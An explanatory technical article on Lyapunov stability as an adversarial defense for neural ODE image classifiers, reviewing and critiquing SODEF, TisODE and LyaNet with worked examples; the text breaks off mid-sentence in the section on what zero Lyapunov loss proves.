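# Lyapunov-stable equilibria as an adversarial defense for neural ODE classifiers

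## What are a neural ODE classifier, a stable equilibrium and a basin of attraction?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a class, such as "cat" or "truck". Neural networks do this well on ordinary pictures, but they can be fooled by an adversarial perturbation, a change chosen to cause an error and too small for a person to notice. One family of defenses puts a differential equation inside the classifier and trains it so that nearby starting points flow towards the same resting point. An altered picture starts close to the original, and the flow brings the two together so that, if the defense works, both get the same class.

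Aleksandr Lyapunov set out the theory of stability in 1892, and engineers applied it to aerospace guidance systems during the Cold War. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2021) applied it to image classifiers with SODEF, which trains image features to lie near stable equilibria. *LyaNet* (Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue, 2022) instead trains the flow so that the classification loss falls as the state follows it.

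### The classifier and its differential equation

A typical classifier of this kind has three parts. A feature extractor h, which is an ordinary network, turns the image x into a list of n numbers, z(0) = h(x). These numbers are the image's features. They live in feature space, whereas the attacker works in input space, the space of images. The neural ODE takes z(0) as the starting state of the equation

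dz/dt = f(z)

and runs it up to an integration time T. The function f is itself a small network, with weights that come from training. A linear read-out then computes one score per class, each a weighted sum of the entries of z(T), and the highest score decides. In SODEF, f has two layers, and Kang and colleagues ran it to T = 5 in many of their experiments. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues let f depend on the image and on time as well, which complicates the definitions below without changing their sense.

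The neural ODE developed from the residual network, or ResNet, in which each layer adds a correction to the state instead of replacing it: z(k+1) = z(k) + f(z(k)). Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically, moves the state forward by a short time Δt with the rule z(t + Δt) ≈ z(t) + Δt · f(z(t)). When Δt = 1, the two formulas are the same, so a residual layer is one Euler step. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) took the limit of more layers and smaller steps, and used a standard ODE solver to compute the result. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they replaced the six residual blocks of a small ResNet with an ODE solver. The new network had an error rate of 0.42% with 0.22 million parameters, compared with 0.41% and 0.60 million for the ResNet.

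The analogy between ResNets and ODEs has limits. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) bounds the distance between a ResNet's states and the solution of the matching ODE. This bound goes to zero with depth only if the layer functions change smoothly from one layer to the next, so a theorem about flows does not automatically apply to every deep ResNet. This matters little for SODEF, because the ODE is itself a layer of the network.

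If f has a finite Lipschitz constant, meaning that the distance between two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their inputs, then exactly one trajectory passes through each state and different trajectories never cross. Kang and colleagues argue that this does not ensure robustness, although some earlier work on neural ODEs treated it as a source of robustness. If f is zero everywhere, for example, trajectories do not cross, but a perturbation at time 0 remains in full at time T, so the defense needs trajectories that converge.

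### Equilibria and the grades of stability

An equilibrium is a state z* with f(z*) = 0, so a trajectory that starts there stays there. Stability has three grades, defined by how trajectories that start near z* behave.

- The equilibrium is Lyapunov-stable if nearby states stay near: for every distance r there is a distance δ such that a trajectory starting within δ of z* remains within r of it forever.
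- It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, all trajectories that start close enough converge to z* as time goes to infinity.
- It is exponentially stable if they converge at a guaranteed rate, so that the distance to z* at time t is at most C · e^(-κt) times the initial distance, for some constants C and κ > 0.

If f = 0, the network's state never moves, so every state satisfies the weakest of these definitions, Lyapunov stability. Lyapunov stability in the strict sense is therefore no defense. The terminology in this literature is slightly confusing because Kang and colleagues use "Lyapunov-stable", the term in their title, for equilibria that pass an eigenvalue test (described below). Such equilibria are asymptotically stable, which is a stronger property.

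The simplest example of the stronger property is dz/dt = -z. Its only equilibrium is 0 and its solution is z(t) = e^(-t) · z(0). If one solution starts from a clean image and another from an attacked image, the gap between them follows the same equation, because the equation is linear, and shrinks by the factor e^(-t). At T = 1 the gap is 37% of its original size, and at T = 5 it is about 0.7%. Kang and colleagues compare the effect to a noise filter. The intuition behind the defense is that if the flow around the right equilibrium looks like dz/dt = -z, almost none of the perturbation reaches the read-out.

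Taken literally, though, this example provides no defense, because the gap between a cat's features and a truck's features also shrinks to 0.7%. If the read-out is a weighted sum with no constant added, every class score shrinks by the same factor and the ranking of the classes does not change. The network therefore classifies every image, clean or attacked, just as it would without the ODE. Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, make a related criticism of methods that make the entire feature space converge to a single equilibrium, which is that these methods also shrink the margins between classes. A useful flow has to shrink perturbations while keeping classes apart, which requires several equilibria.

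If f has several equilibria, it cannot be linear, and we have to test each equilibrium separately for stability. The standard test uses the Jacobian J, the n-by-n matrix of partial derivatives of f, evaluated at the equilibrium z*. A small perturbation d from z* approximately obeys the linear equation dd/dt = J · d. If all eigenvalues of J have negative real part, small perturbations die out and z* is asymptotically stable. In one dimension, J is the slope of f, which is -1 for dz/dt = -z.

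Kang and colleagues cite the Hartman–Grobman theorem as justification. It applies when no eigenvalue of J has real part exactly zero, and it says that in some neighbourhood of z*, a continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse turns the true flow into the flow of the linear equation. The theorem doesn't give the size of this neighbourhood, so the eigenvalue test is a local result. It establishes that sufficiently small perturbations vanish, but not how small they must be.

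The test also doesn't show how much of a perturbation remains at a finite time. Consider two features with dz₁/dt = -z₁ + 10z₂ and dz₂/dt = -z₂. Both eigenvalues are -1, as in the simple example. But a perturbation of size 1 in z₂ also changes z₁ by 10t · e^(-t), which is about 3.7 at time 1 and 0.34 at time 5. The eigenvalues alone might have suggested that only 0.7% of the perturbation would remain at time 5, rather than about a third.

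### Basins of attraction and Lyapunov functions

The set of all starting states that converge to a given equilibrium is its basin of attraction. Many papers use the name "region of attraction" for the same set. A toy classifier with a single feature makes the idea concrete. Let

dz/dt = (z - z³)/2,

and let the read-out return class A when z(T) is positive and class B when it is negative. The equilibria are -1, 0 and 1. The slope of f is -1 at both outer points, so they are asymptotically stable, and +1/2 at 0, which is unstable. Every positive starting state flows to 1 and every negative one to -1. The two basins meet at 0.

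Suppose a clean image of class A has the feature 0.9. If an attacker pushes it down to 0.6, the attack has very little effect. By T = 5 the clean state reaches 0.999 and the attacked state 0.994, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.3 to 0.005. If the attacker pushes the feature to -0.1 instead, it lands just inside the other basin. The flow then enlarges the error, driving the state to -0.77 by T = 5, on its way to -1.

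Two states in the same basin can also move apart before they converge. Trajectories that start at 0.1 and 0.01 both converge to 1 eventually, but at T = 5 they are at 0.77 and 0.12, and the gap between them has grown from 0.09 to 0.65. Sharing a basin only guarantees that they converge as time goes to infinity, and the classifier stops at T.

The toy model also shows why the eigenvalue test cannot measure the size of a basin. Shrinking the whole axis a thousandfold, equilibria included, leaves the slopes at the outer equilibria at -1 but reduces each one's distance to the edge of its basin from 1 to 0.001.

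In feature spaces with dozens or hundreds of dimensions, nobody can draw the basin or follow every trajectory. Lyapunov's second method instead requires finding a function V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along the flow, which means that ∇V(z) · f(z) < 0 at every state in some region except the equilibrium. V behaves like the energy of a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl under friction. Checking the condition does not require solving the differential equation, because it involves only V and f at one state at a time. If V decreases at a rate of at least κV, then the stronger bound V(z(t)) ≤ V(z(0)) · e^(-κt) holds, which is the form of exponential stability in LyaNet.

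The sublevel sets of a Lyapunov function V can identify part of the basin. The sublevel set at height c contains all states where V is at most c. If V does not increase anywhere on a closed and bounded sublevel set, a trajectory that starts inside never leaves, a property called forward invariance. If V also strictly decreases there except at the equilibrium, the trajectory converges, and the connected piece of the sublevel set around the equilibrium lies inside the basin. *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (2020) bases its method on this standard fact. In the toy classifier, V = (z - 1)² changes at the rate -z(z + 1)(z - 1)², which is negative for all positive z other than 1. Any height c below 1 gives an interval around 1 that lies inside the basin, and together these intervals cover the states between 0 and 2.

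The true basin is every positive number, so the estimate from V leaves out most of it. This is typical, because a sublevel set is only an inner estimate. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (2026) points out that different Lyapunov functions for the same system give different estimates. Lyapunov functions that give good estimates are hard to find in high dimensions. The 2020 method's computing and storage requirements stay moderate as the dimension grows only if the Lyapunov function has a special compositional structure, and according to the paper, they cannot be kept moderate in general.

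### Attacks and the accuracy that survives them

The attacker changes the image x, whereas the stability theory above concerns the state z. The feature extractor h maps x to the starting state z(0). If h has Lipschitz constant L, an image change of length ε moves z(0) by at most L · ε, so when L is large, a change too small to see can move z(0) a long way.

A perturbation budget ε limits how much an attacker may change an image. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an image within distance ε of a correctly classified original that the network assigns to another class. Distance is usually measured by the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or the l2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change. With pixel values between 0 and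 1, common budgets are 8/255 in l-infinity and about 0.5 in l2. These budgets allow quite different changes. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values. Shifting every one of them by 8/255 makes a change of l2 length 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. The l2 budget allows an attacker to change a single value by half its range, which is far more than the l-infinity budget allows.

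In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker lacks this access but can, for example, use a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on a substitute network and then feeds the altered image to the target network.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the most common white-box attack. It starts at the original image or a random point nearby, takes a step that increases the classification loss, moves the image back inside the perturbation budget if the step left it, and repeats. Croce and Hein found that PGD often overestimates robustness, partly because of its fixed step size and partly because the gradient of the usual loss function can round to zero when the network is very confident. Their alternative, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that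 adapt their step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients, so it can still work under gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial images exist. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

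Robust accuracy is the accuracy that remains under an attack. A better attack might find adversarial versions of images that this one failed to change, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on the accuracy under the worst possible perturbations. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on that worst-case accuracy, given the same classifier, test images and perturbation budget. It counts only the test images for which there is a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the correct answer, so it leaves out images that are safe but for which the proof method is too weak.

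## How does SODEF train image features to lie near stable equilibria?

SODEF was a response to an earlier defense, TisODE ("time-invariant steady neural ODE"), whose training penalises motion in the flow. Kang and colleagues kept a version of that penalty, fixed the read-out in advance and added conditions on the Jacobian of f.

### TisODE and its steady-state penalty

In *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Yan, Du and colleagues (2019) first compared plain neural ODE classifiers with convolutional networks of about the same size. The neural ODEs were more accurate under attack. After both kinds of network had trained on clean images and noisy copies of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, PGD with an l-infinity budget of 5/255 reduced the convolutional network to 14.0% accuracy and the neural ODE to 27.2%. They attributed the difference to the fact that ODE trajectories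 never cross. With a single feature, trajectories that start between two others stay between them, so the gap between the outer two limits how far a perturbed state can end up from the clean one.

With one feature, a trajectory that starts between two others stays between them, but those two may spread apart. In the toy classifier of the previous section, the states that start at 0.01 and 0.1 are 0.65 apart at T = 5. With two or more features, trajectories can pass around each other, so this limit no longer holds.

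To improve on the plain neural ODE, Yan and colleagues wanted to control the gap at time T between a clean trajectory and a perturbed one. A standard result, Grönwall's inequality, bounds this gap in terms of the Lipschitz constant of f, but that constant is very hard to control directly. They removed the dependence of f on time instead, so that the path of a state depends only on where it starts. Suppose a perturbation moves the starting state z(0) to a point that the clean trajectory itself reaches a little later, at time T'. The perturbed trajectory is then the clean one with a head start of T', and its output is z(T + T') instead of z(T). If T' is at most T, the gap between the two outputs cannot exceed the total movement of the clean state between T and 2T. TisODE therefore adds this penalty to the training loss:

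L_ss = sum over training images of ‖ ∫ |f(z(t))| dt ‖, with the integral running from T to 2T.

The bars around f mean the absolute value of each coordinate. When these values are small, the state has almost stopped changing by the time the read-out uses it. In the experiments, T was 1 and the penalty had weight 0.1.

The derivation covers only perturbations along the clean trajectory, but an attacker can perturb features in other directions. Kang and colleagues object that f = 0 satisfies the penalty perfectly, yet leaves every perturbation unchanged. The penalty can also be zero when perturbations grow. If dz/dt = z and a clean image has the feature 0, the clean state never moves, so the penalty is zero, but a perturbation grows by a factor of 2.7 by T = 1. The penalty measures only whether clean states are at rest, which they can be at an unstable equilibrium.

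Yan and colleagues also measured only a modest gain. Under the same PGD attack on SVHN, TisODE reached 28.2%, one point more than the plain neural ODE. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, TisODE reached 13.2% and the plain neural ODE reached 13.0%.

### A read-out that keeps the classes apart

If the equilibria of two classes lie close together, the stable neighbourhood around each may be very small. To discourage this, Kang and colleagues choose the read-out before training and keep it fixed. It has one unit vector for each class, v_1 to v_k, and the score of class l is the inner product of v_l with the final state z(T). An image scores highly for a class if its final state points along that class's vector, so the vectors should point in directions as different as possible.

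Lemma 2 of Kang and colleagues shows that among k unit vectors in a space of at least k dimensions, the largest cosine between any two is at least -1/(k-1), and that some arrangement attains this value. The bound holds because the squared length of the sum v_1 + ... + v_k cannot be negative. This squared length equals k plus the cosines of all k(k-1) ordered pairs, so the average cosine is at least -1/(k-1), and the largest cosine cannot be below the average. In the best arrangement, which attains the bound, all the cosines are equal. Two classes get opposite directions, three get directions 120 degrees apart, and ten get directions about 96 degrees apart, with a cosine of -1/9. To construct the vectors, Kang and colleagues write down the matrix of cosines they want and factorise it using its eigenvectors.

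Suppose z(T) has length r and points exactly along its own class vector. With the optimal vectors for ten classes, it must move 0.745r before another class overtakes it. With ten perpendicular vectors the distance would be 0.707r, so the optimal angle adds only about 5% to the margin. Most of the benefit probably comes from keeping the vectors fixed during training, which forces the training to separate the features of similar classes. A trained read-out might instead place the vectors of two similar classes much closer together.

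Kang and colleagues tested the fixed read-out on its own by attaching it to a plain neural ODE and to TisODE, training without noisy or adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, under PGD with a budget of 0.1 (more than three times the common 8/255), accuracy rose from 7.8% to 14.7% for the plain neural ODE and from 7.4% to 16.2% for TisODE. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.0 and 5.6 points, respectively. Under FGSM, a weaker attack that takes a single gradient step, the plain neural ODE improved much more, from 12.9% to 47.6%. On MNIST, under PGD with a budget of 0.3, TisODE's accuracy rose from 0.4% to 20.2%, while the plain neural ODE's stayed at 0.3%.

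Lemma 2 concerns only the read-out vectors, so SODEF also needs conditions on f to place equilibria near those vectors and control how nearby states move.

### Three constraints on the flow

Write J for the Jacobian of f at the starting state z(0) of an image. Kang and colleagues minimise the classification loss subject to three constraints:

- The average length of f(z(0)) over all images is below a small bound b.
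- For each coordinate i, the average of the diagonal entry J_ii is negative.
- For each coordinate i, the average of |J_ii| is larger than the average sum of the absolute values of the other entries in row i.

The bound on f resembles TisODE's penalty, but it applies at time 0 instead of after time T, so clean features should start almost at rest. The feature extractor therefore does most of the classification, and the ODE mainly pulls perturbed features back.

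The other two constraints come from the Levy–Desplanques theorem. A matrix is strictly diagonally dominant if, in every row, the diagonal entry is larger in absolute value than all the other entries of the row together. By the theorem, if the diagonal entries are also negative, every eigenvalue has negative real part. To see why, take an eigenvalue λ with eigenvector u, and let u_i be the entry of u with the largest absolute value. Row i of the equation J · u = λu gives

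(λ - J_ii) · u_i = sum of J_ij · u_j over all j other than i.

No u_j is larger than u_i in absolute value, so the distance from λ to J_ii is at most the sum of |J_ij| over j ≠ i. Every eigenvalue therefore lies in a disc centred on some diagonal entry, with radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. If the diagonal entry is negative and its absolute value exceeds the radius, every point in the disc has negative real part. For the matrix with rows (-3, 1) and (2, -4), the discs have centres -3 and -4 and radii 1 and 2, and the eigenvalues are -2 and -5.

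Kang and colleagues constrain sums of the Jacobian's entries because these are simpler to work with than its eigenvalues, which take a lot of computation to constrain when the matrix is large. However, the condition excludes many stable matrices, including the two-feature example from the previous section, with rows (-1, 10) and (0, -1). Both of its eigenvalues are -1, but about a third of a perturbation can remain at time 5. Its first row fails the condition because the off-diagonal entry, 10, is larger than the absolute value of the diagonal entry, 1.

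Excluding that matrix is an advantage because the eigenvalue test allows a small perturbation to grow before it decays. With diagonal dominance and a negative diagonal, the perturbation's largest coordinate starts to shrink immediately, because the damping from its own diagonal entry outweighs the combined effect of all the other coordinates. If this condition holds at every state along the trajectory, the perturbation never grows, as measured by its largest coordinate.

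### What the training loss enforces

The theorem's conditions must hold for each individual matrix, but SODEF's constraints hold only on average over images. Suppose J_ii is -3 for 80% of images and +1 for the other 20%, and all off-diagonal entries are zero. The average of J_ii is -2.2 and the average of |J_ii| is 2.6, so both Jacobian constraints hold. But perturbations in coordinate i still grow for the 20% of images where J_ii is +1.

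Even if the constraints held at every point, they would not guarantee a nearby equilibrium. For example, suppose z has one feature, f(z) = 0.05 · e^(-z), and all clean features lie between 0 and 1. In that range, f is at most 0.05 and its slope is negative, so all three constraints hold for b = 0.1. But f is never zero, so there is no equilibrium and every state keeps increasing. The constraints imply a nearby equilibrium only if the slope is steep enough relative to the size of f, and stays steep over the distance the state would have to travel.

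In practice, Kang and colleagues replace the constraints with penalties. For each training image, the loss is

cross-entropy + α1 · ‖f(z(0))‖ + α2 · exp(sum of J_ii) + α3 · exp(sum of (-|J_ii| + Σ|J_ij|)),

where both outer sums run over all coordinates i, and the inner one over all j other than i. Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss. The exponential function is there because it has a lower bound of zero. Without it, the training could reduce the loss indefinitely by making the diagonal entries ever more negative, and these terms would swamp the rest.

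For the first 30 epochs (passes through the training set), Kang and colleagues hold f fixed and train the feature extractor with cross-entropy alone. For the next 120 epochs, they train both parts with the full loss, using α1 = 1 and α2 = α3 = 0.05. They also attached SODEF to networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. According to Kang and colleagues' code repository, the weights of one such network, TRADES, stayed frozen throughout, so the extractor cannot move its features towards the equilibria, and the layers after it have to adapt to fixed features.

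This loss is stricter than the constraints across images because it applies the exponential to each image separately. An image whose diagonal entries have a large positive sum adds a large penalty, which images with low penalties cannot fully offset. But the loss is much weaker than the constraints within an image, because it sums all the coordinates before applying the exponential, so a very negative entry in one coordinate can outweigh a positive entry in another. The table compares three Jacobians with two features each.

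| Jacobian | Diagonal penalty | Dominance penalty | Largest eigenvalue | Greatest factor by which a perturbation changes by T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(-1, -1) | 0.14 | 0.14 | -1 | 0.007 |
| diag(-10, +1) | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | +1 | 148 |
| rows (-1, 10) and (0, -1) | 0.14 | 2,981 | -1 | 0.34 |

The diagonal matrix diag(-10, +1) has a diagonal sum of -9 and a dominance sum of -11, so both penalties are almost zero and far smaller than for the stable matrix diag(-1, -1). Yet diag(-10, +1) is unstable, and a perturbation of 0.01 in the second coordinate grows to about 1.5 by T = 5. The dominance penalty uses the absolute value of each diagonal entry, so it is the same for +1 and -1. Requiring each diagonal entry to be negative would rule out the +1, but the penalty for that condition uses the sum over coordinates, where the -10 outweighs the +1.

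The matrix diag(-10, +1) violates the constraints as Kang and colleagues state them, because those constraints apply to each coordinate separately. The gap arises in translating the constraints into the printed loss. An easy fix would be to apply the exponential to each diagonal entry before summing, which would make the diagonal penalty for this matrix about 2.7.

Cross-entropy discourages growth that mixes up the classes. But growth along a direction that separates two classes increases the margin between them, so cross-entropy may even favour it. The loss therefore does not rule out unstable directions, and measurements are needed to tell whether trained networks have them. Kang and colleagues perturbed the features of trained networks directly, in a test that bears on the size of the basins.

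### Can every feature be a stable equilibrium?

Ideally, the features of every clean image would be a stable equilibrium. Kang and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that, for any finite set of distinct points, there is a smooth f that is zero at all of them and has any chosen Jacobian at each. The features of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images could therefore be made stable equilibria. But the lemma gives no lower limit on the size of their basins, and the features of a new image, clean or attacked, could fall anywhere between these equilibria.

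Their Lemma 3 shows that this ideal is unattainable if the features of possible images are spread continuously over some open part of feature space, since no continuous f can make almost all of them stable equilibria. Such an f would be zero almost everywhere in that part and therefore, by continuity, everywhere in it. Its Jacobian there would also be zero, and so would all the eigenvalues, which need to be negative. More intuitively, an asymptotically stable equilibrium attracts all the states around it, so none of those states can also be an equilibrium.

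For most clean images, z(0) is not an equilibrium, so the perturbed state does not return to it. At best, the clean and perturbed states both move towards the same equilibrium.

In Theorem 4, the corresponding positive result, Kang and colleagues require f to be small on average at the features, rather than zero. They conclude that, under mild conditions, for every bound b > 0 some continuous f with finitely many stable equilibria satisfies all three constraints. They assume that each class's features occupy a closed and bounded region and that these regions do not overlap.

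The proof has a gap. It builds f one coordinate at a time, so the i-th entry of f depends only on the i-th feature. Each class has its own rule for that entry, which applies over the range of values the class covers in coordinate i. These ranges can overlap even when the classes' regions are far apart, and the rules can then conflict. For example, suppose class A occupies a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0) and class B a disc of radius 1 around (0.5, 5), and each class's rule is a straight line of slope -β that reaches zero at the centre of its disc. The discs do not touch, but in the first coordinate A covers -1 to 1 and B covers -0.5 to 1.5. At 0.2, the rule for A gives -0.2β and the rule for B gives +0.3β, but a function of the first feature alone can have only one value there. To avoid such conflicts, the classes would generally need separate ranges in every coordinate, which is a much stronger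 condition than the theorem assumes.

The theorem itself survives, because a different f avoids the problem. Choose a point z_l inside the region of each class l, and let

f(z) = -β · (z - z_l) for all z in the region of class l.

The rule now depends on the whole state instead of one coordinate. The regions are closed, bounded and separate, so there is a positive distance between them, and a smooth function can join the pieces across the gaps. Everywhere in the region of class l, the Jacobian has -β on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the two Jacobian constraints hold for every image, not only on average. The length of f is β times the distance to z_l, so a small enough β brings it below any bound b.

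The repaired construction also does not need Kang and colleagues' assumption that the feature extractor is injective, meaning that different images never have the same features. It needs only separate regions for the classes. A continuous network that reduces 3,072 pixel values to fewer features cannot be injective on a full-dimensional set of images, such as all the images within an attacker's budget.

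That remaining assumption is still strong, because it means the extractor already separates the clean images perfectly. It also covers only clean images, so an attack may move a cat's features into another class's region, where this f would draw them towards the wrong equilibrium. Li, Zou and Liu list this dependence on the extractor among SODEF's drawbacks in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks via Neural Dynamic System*, although their own design reuses SODEF's Jacobian constraints.

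### The price of a small f

In the repaired construction, β is also the rate at which the flow shrinks perturbations. The distance between two states in the same class's region shrinks by a factor of e^(-βt), as long as both stay where the formula applies. A good defense needs a large β, but the constraint on f limits β because the flow cannot pull strongly on distant states while hardly moving them.

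Take a bound of b = 0.1 and suppose that the region of each class is a ball of radius 1 around its equilibrium. If f must stay below 0.1 everywhere in the ball, β can be at most 0.1. Over T = 5, a perturbation then shrinks to e^(-0.5), or about 0.61 of its original size. The flow dz/dt = -z, which illustrated the idea of the defense in the previous section, would reduce it to 0.7%. At a rate of 0.1, shrinking a perturbation to 1% takes until about T = 46. (The actual constraint bounds the average of f over the images, but this changes little: in a ball with many dimensions, almost all of the volume lies close to the surface.)

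No choice of f avoids this limit everywhere at once. With a single feature between -1 and 1, the average slope of f is half the difference between its values at the two ends. If f never exceeds 0.1 in size, the average slope cannot be below -0.1. An f with many steep equilibria side by side must rise between them, and perturbations grow where it rises. In more dimensions, the same limit of -0.1 applies to the average diagonal entry of J. This follows from the divergence theorem, which relates the average of the diagonal sum of J over a ball to the flow through the ball's surface.

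The extractor is also trained, so it can loosen the limit. If it packs the features of each class into a ball of radius 0.1 instead of 1, the same bound on f allows a β of 1. But the penalties in the loss do little to encourage a larger β. They add up the diagonal entries before taking the exponential, so with 64 features and β = 0.1 the sum is -6.4 and the exponential is below 0.002. A faster rate would barely reduce it. With the published weights and all features at distance 1 from their equilibrium, the three penalties together are smallest at a β of about 0.03, which leaves 87% of a perturbation at T = 5. At distance 0.1 the best value rises only to about 0.065. Any stronger contraction in a trained network of this kind would have to come from the cross-entropy term, which in SODEF's standard training uses only clean images.

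## How does LyaNet make the classification loss fall along the flow?

In SODEF the classification loss depends only on the final state z(T), and separate penalties shape the flow near the features. LyaNet uses the classification loss for both purposes. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues take this loss as the Lyapunov function V and penalise the network wherever V does not fall fast enough. Because they choose V first and then train a flow to suit it, they do not have to search for a Lyapunov function, which is the hard part of the usual theory.

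### The loss as a Lyapunov function

A LyaNet classifier runs the equation

dz/dt = f(z, x, t)

from time 0 to T = 1, where x is the image. The softmax function turns the read-out's class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class y. It is zero only if that probability is 1, and a value below log 2, about 0.69, means that the correct class has more than half the probability and therefore wins. V_y(z) is this loss, computed as if the network stopped at state z and gave its answer there.

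Ordinary training of a neural ODE looks only at V_y(z(1)). The path to the final state can wander, and Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues show a two-dimensional toy example in which such a flow points towards the wrong answer over part of the state space, although the trained network classifies about as well as its LyaNet counterpart. They ask for more, namely that at each state

∇V_y(z) · f(z, x, t) ≤ -κ · V_y(z).

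The left side is the rate at which the loss changes as the state moves, so the loss must fall at a rate of at least κ times its current value. The point-wise Lyapunov loss measures by how much a given state violates this condition:

max{0, ∇V_y(z) · f(z, x, t) + κ · V_y(z)}.

With two classes, the condition sets a minimum rate at which the margin m, the score of the correct class minus the score of the other, must grow. The loss is V = log(1 + e^(-m)), and the required rate is 1.39κ when the scores are equal, 3.2κ when the correct class is behind by 3, and 1.02κ when it is ahead by 3. Far into the correct region, the required rate approaches κ rather than zero, because the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero. A flow that meets the condition everywhere therefore has no equilibrium, and the state keeps moving outwards for as long as the flow runs.

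### One starting state for every image

In their algorithms, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues start the state at z(0) = 0 for every image, so the image affects the flow only through f. Their general definition also lets the starting state depend on the image, as in SODEF. In their main design, a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer residual network) processes the image and its output sets the parameters of the flow, while the state has only one dimension per class.

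In SODEF, an attack displaces the starting state once, and the flow then has until time T to erase the displacement. In LyaNet, the clean and attacked images start from the same state but follow different differential equations, so the attack acts throughout the flow.

A one-dimensional example shows how much this matters. Suppose that

dz/dt = κ · (a(x) - z),

where a(x) is a target that an ordinary network computes from the image. The solution that starts from 0 has z(1) = (1 - e^(-κ)) · a(x). With κ = 5, a displacement of the starting state would shrink to 0.7% of its size by time 1, just as in the example dz/dt = -z run to T = 5. But if an attack moves the target a(x) by some amount, 99.3% of that movement reaches z(1). Strong contraction makes the state follow the target closely, and the target of an attacked image may be the wrong one.

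The flow should carry every state to "cat" when the image shows a cat, and the same states to "truck" when it shows a truck, so the idea of a basin shared by all cats does not apply here. An attacked cat image has its own flow, and whether that flow still leads from the state 0 to "cat" depends on how much f changes when the image changes.

### Training on sampled states

The first of LyaNet's two algorithms, Monte Carlo training, checks the condition on V at random states and never solves the differential equation. For each training image it

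- draws a number of random states z and times t, independently of each other,
- computes the point-wise Lyapunov loss at each of them,
- adjusts the weights of the network to reduce the sum.

The states come from a cube centred on 0. LyaNet chooses the half-width s so that the loss is e^(-κ) at the corner with s for the correct class and -s for all the others. With ten classes and κ = 5, s is about 3.6 if the state entries are the class scores.

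Uniform samples from a high-dimensional cube rarely land near the starting state at its center. The inner cube of half the width holds about a thousandth of the volume in 10 dimensions and about 10^(-30) of it in 100. For high-dimensional states, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues instead draw a random direction and a distance chosen uniformly between 0 and the maximum, so that about half the samples fall within half the maximum distance. They report that 500 samples per image were enough for 100-dimensional states. This was enough to estimate an average, but a guarantee has to rule out violations at every state, including those between the samples. Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), who extend LyaNet in *FI-ODE*, note that such a guarantee may need an intractable number of uniform samples.

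The theorems use the Lyapunov loss, which averages the point-wise loss over training images and over the states that each image's trajectory visits. The sampled objective is not in general an upper bound on this loss, although the 2022 paper describes it as one. If the point-wise loss is 1 on a region that holds 1% of the samples and 0 elsewhere, the sampled objective is 0.01, but a trajectory that stays in that region has a Lyapunov loss of 1. In his doctoral thesis, *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control*, Jimenez Rodriguez (2026) replaces the bound with an approximation. He keeps the valid claim that if the exact average over the whole region is zero, there is no violation anywhere in it, and so none on any trajectory inside it.

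Avoiding the ODE solver did not make training faster in practice. According to the thesis, with 64 images per batch, one pass through CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) took 151 seconds with Monte Carlo training and 184 seconds with the solver. With 128 images per batch, Monte Carlo training took 171 seconds and the solver took 105. The main experiments used batches of 64 for LyaNet and 128 for the networks trained through a solver, so the relevant comparison is 151 seconds for LyaNet and 105 for the solver.

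### Training along the trajectory

Some networks have states with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, where random samples almost never land near the states that the network visits. For these, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues use a second algorithm, path-integral training. It runs the ODE, records the state at evenly spaced times, and penalises

max{0, V(z_j) - (1 - κ) · V(z_(j-1))},

where z_j is the state at the j-th recorded time. The loss must therefore fall to at most 1 - κ times its previous value at each step. Here κ is a fraction per step, between 0 and 1, and no longer a rate per unit of time.

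Jimenez Rodriguez gives κ = 0.999955 for the main experiments, so each step would have to remove all but 0.0045% of the loss, which no realistic flow does repeatedly. The subtracted term is negligible unless the previous loss was enormous, so the algorithm essentially minimizes V(z_j), the ordinary classification loss at each recorded time. In effect, this trains the network to give the right answer early and to keep giving it. That is a sensible aim, but it has little to do with an exponential rate of decay.

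His tests of other values on CIFAR-100 are consistent with this interpretation. Clean test error was 35.8% at the published setting, 37.1% at κ = 0.9, 39.9% at 0.09 and 47.7% at 0.009. At the smallest value, the loss could still be at 91% of its initial value after ten steps without any violation, so the penalty does little to push the model toward a correct answer.

With Monte Carlo training, the clean test error was 43.2% at κ = 0.1, 39.8% at κ = 1, 41.1% at κ = 5 (the setting used in the main experiments) and 40.5% at κ = 10. Jimenez Rodriguez interprets the minimum at κ = 1 as the result of a trade-off between stability and expressiveness. The errors at the three larger κ values span only 1.3 percentage points and do not rise steadily with κ, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

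### What zero Lyapunov loss proves

Theorem 2 of Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues says that if the Lyapunov loss is exactly zero, then for every training image and every time t between 0 and 1,

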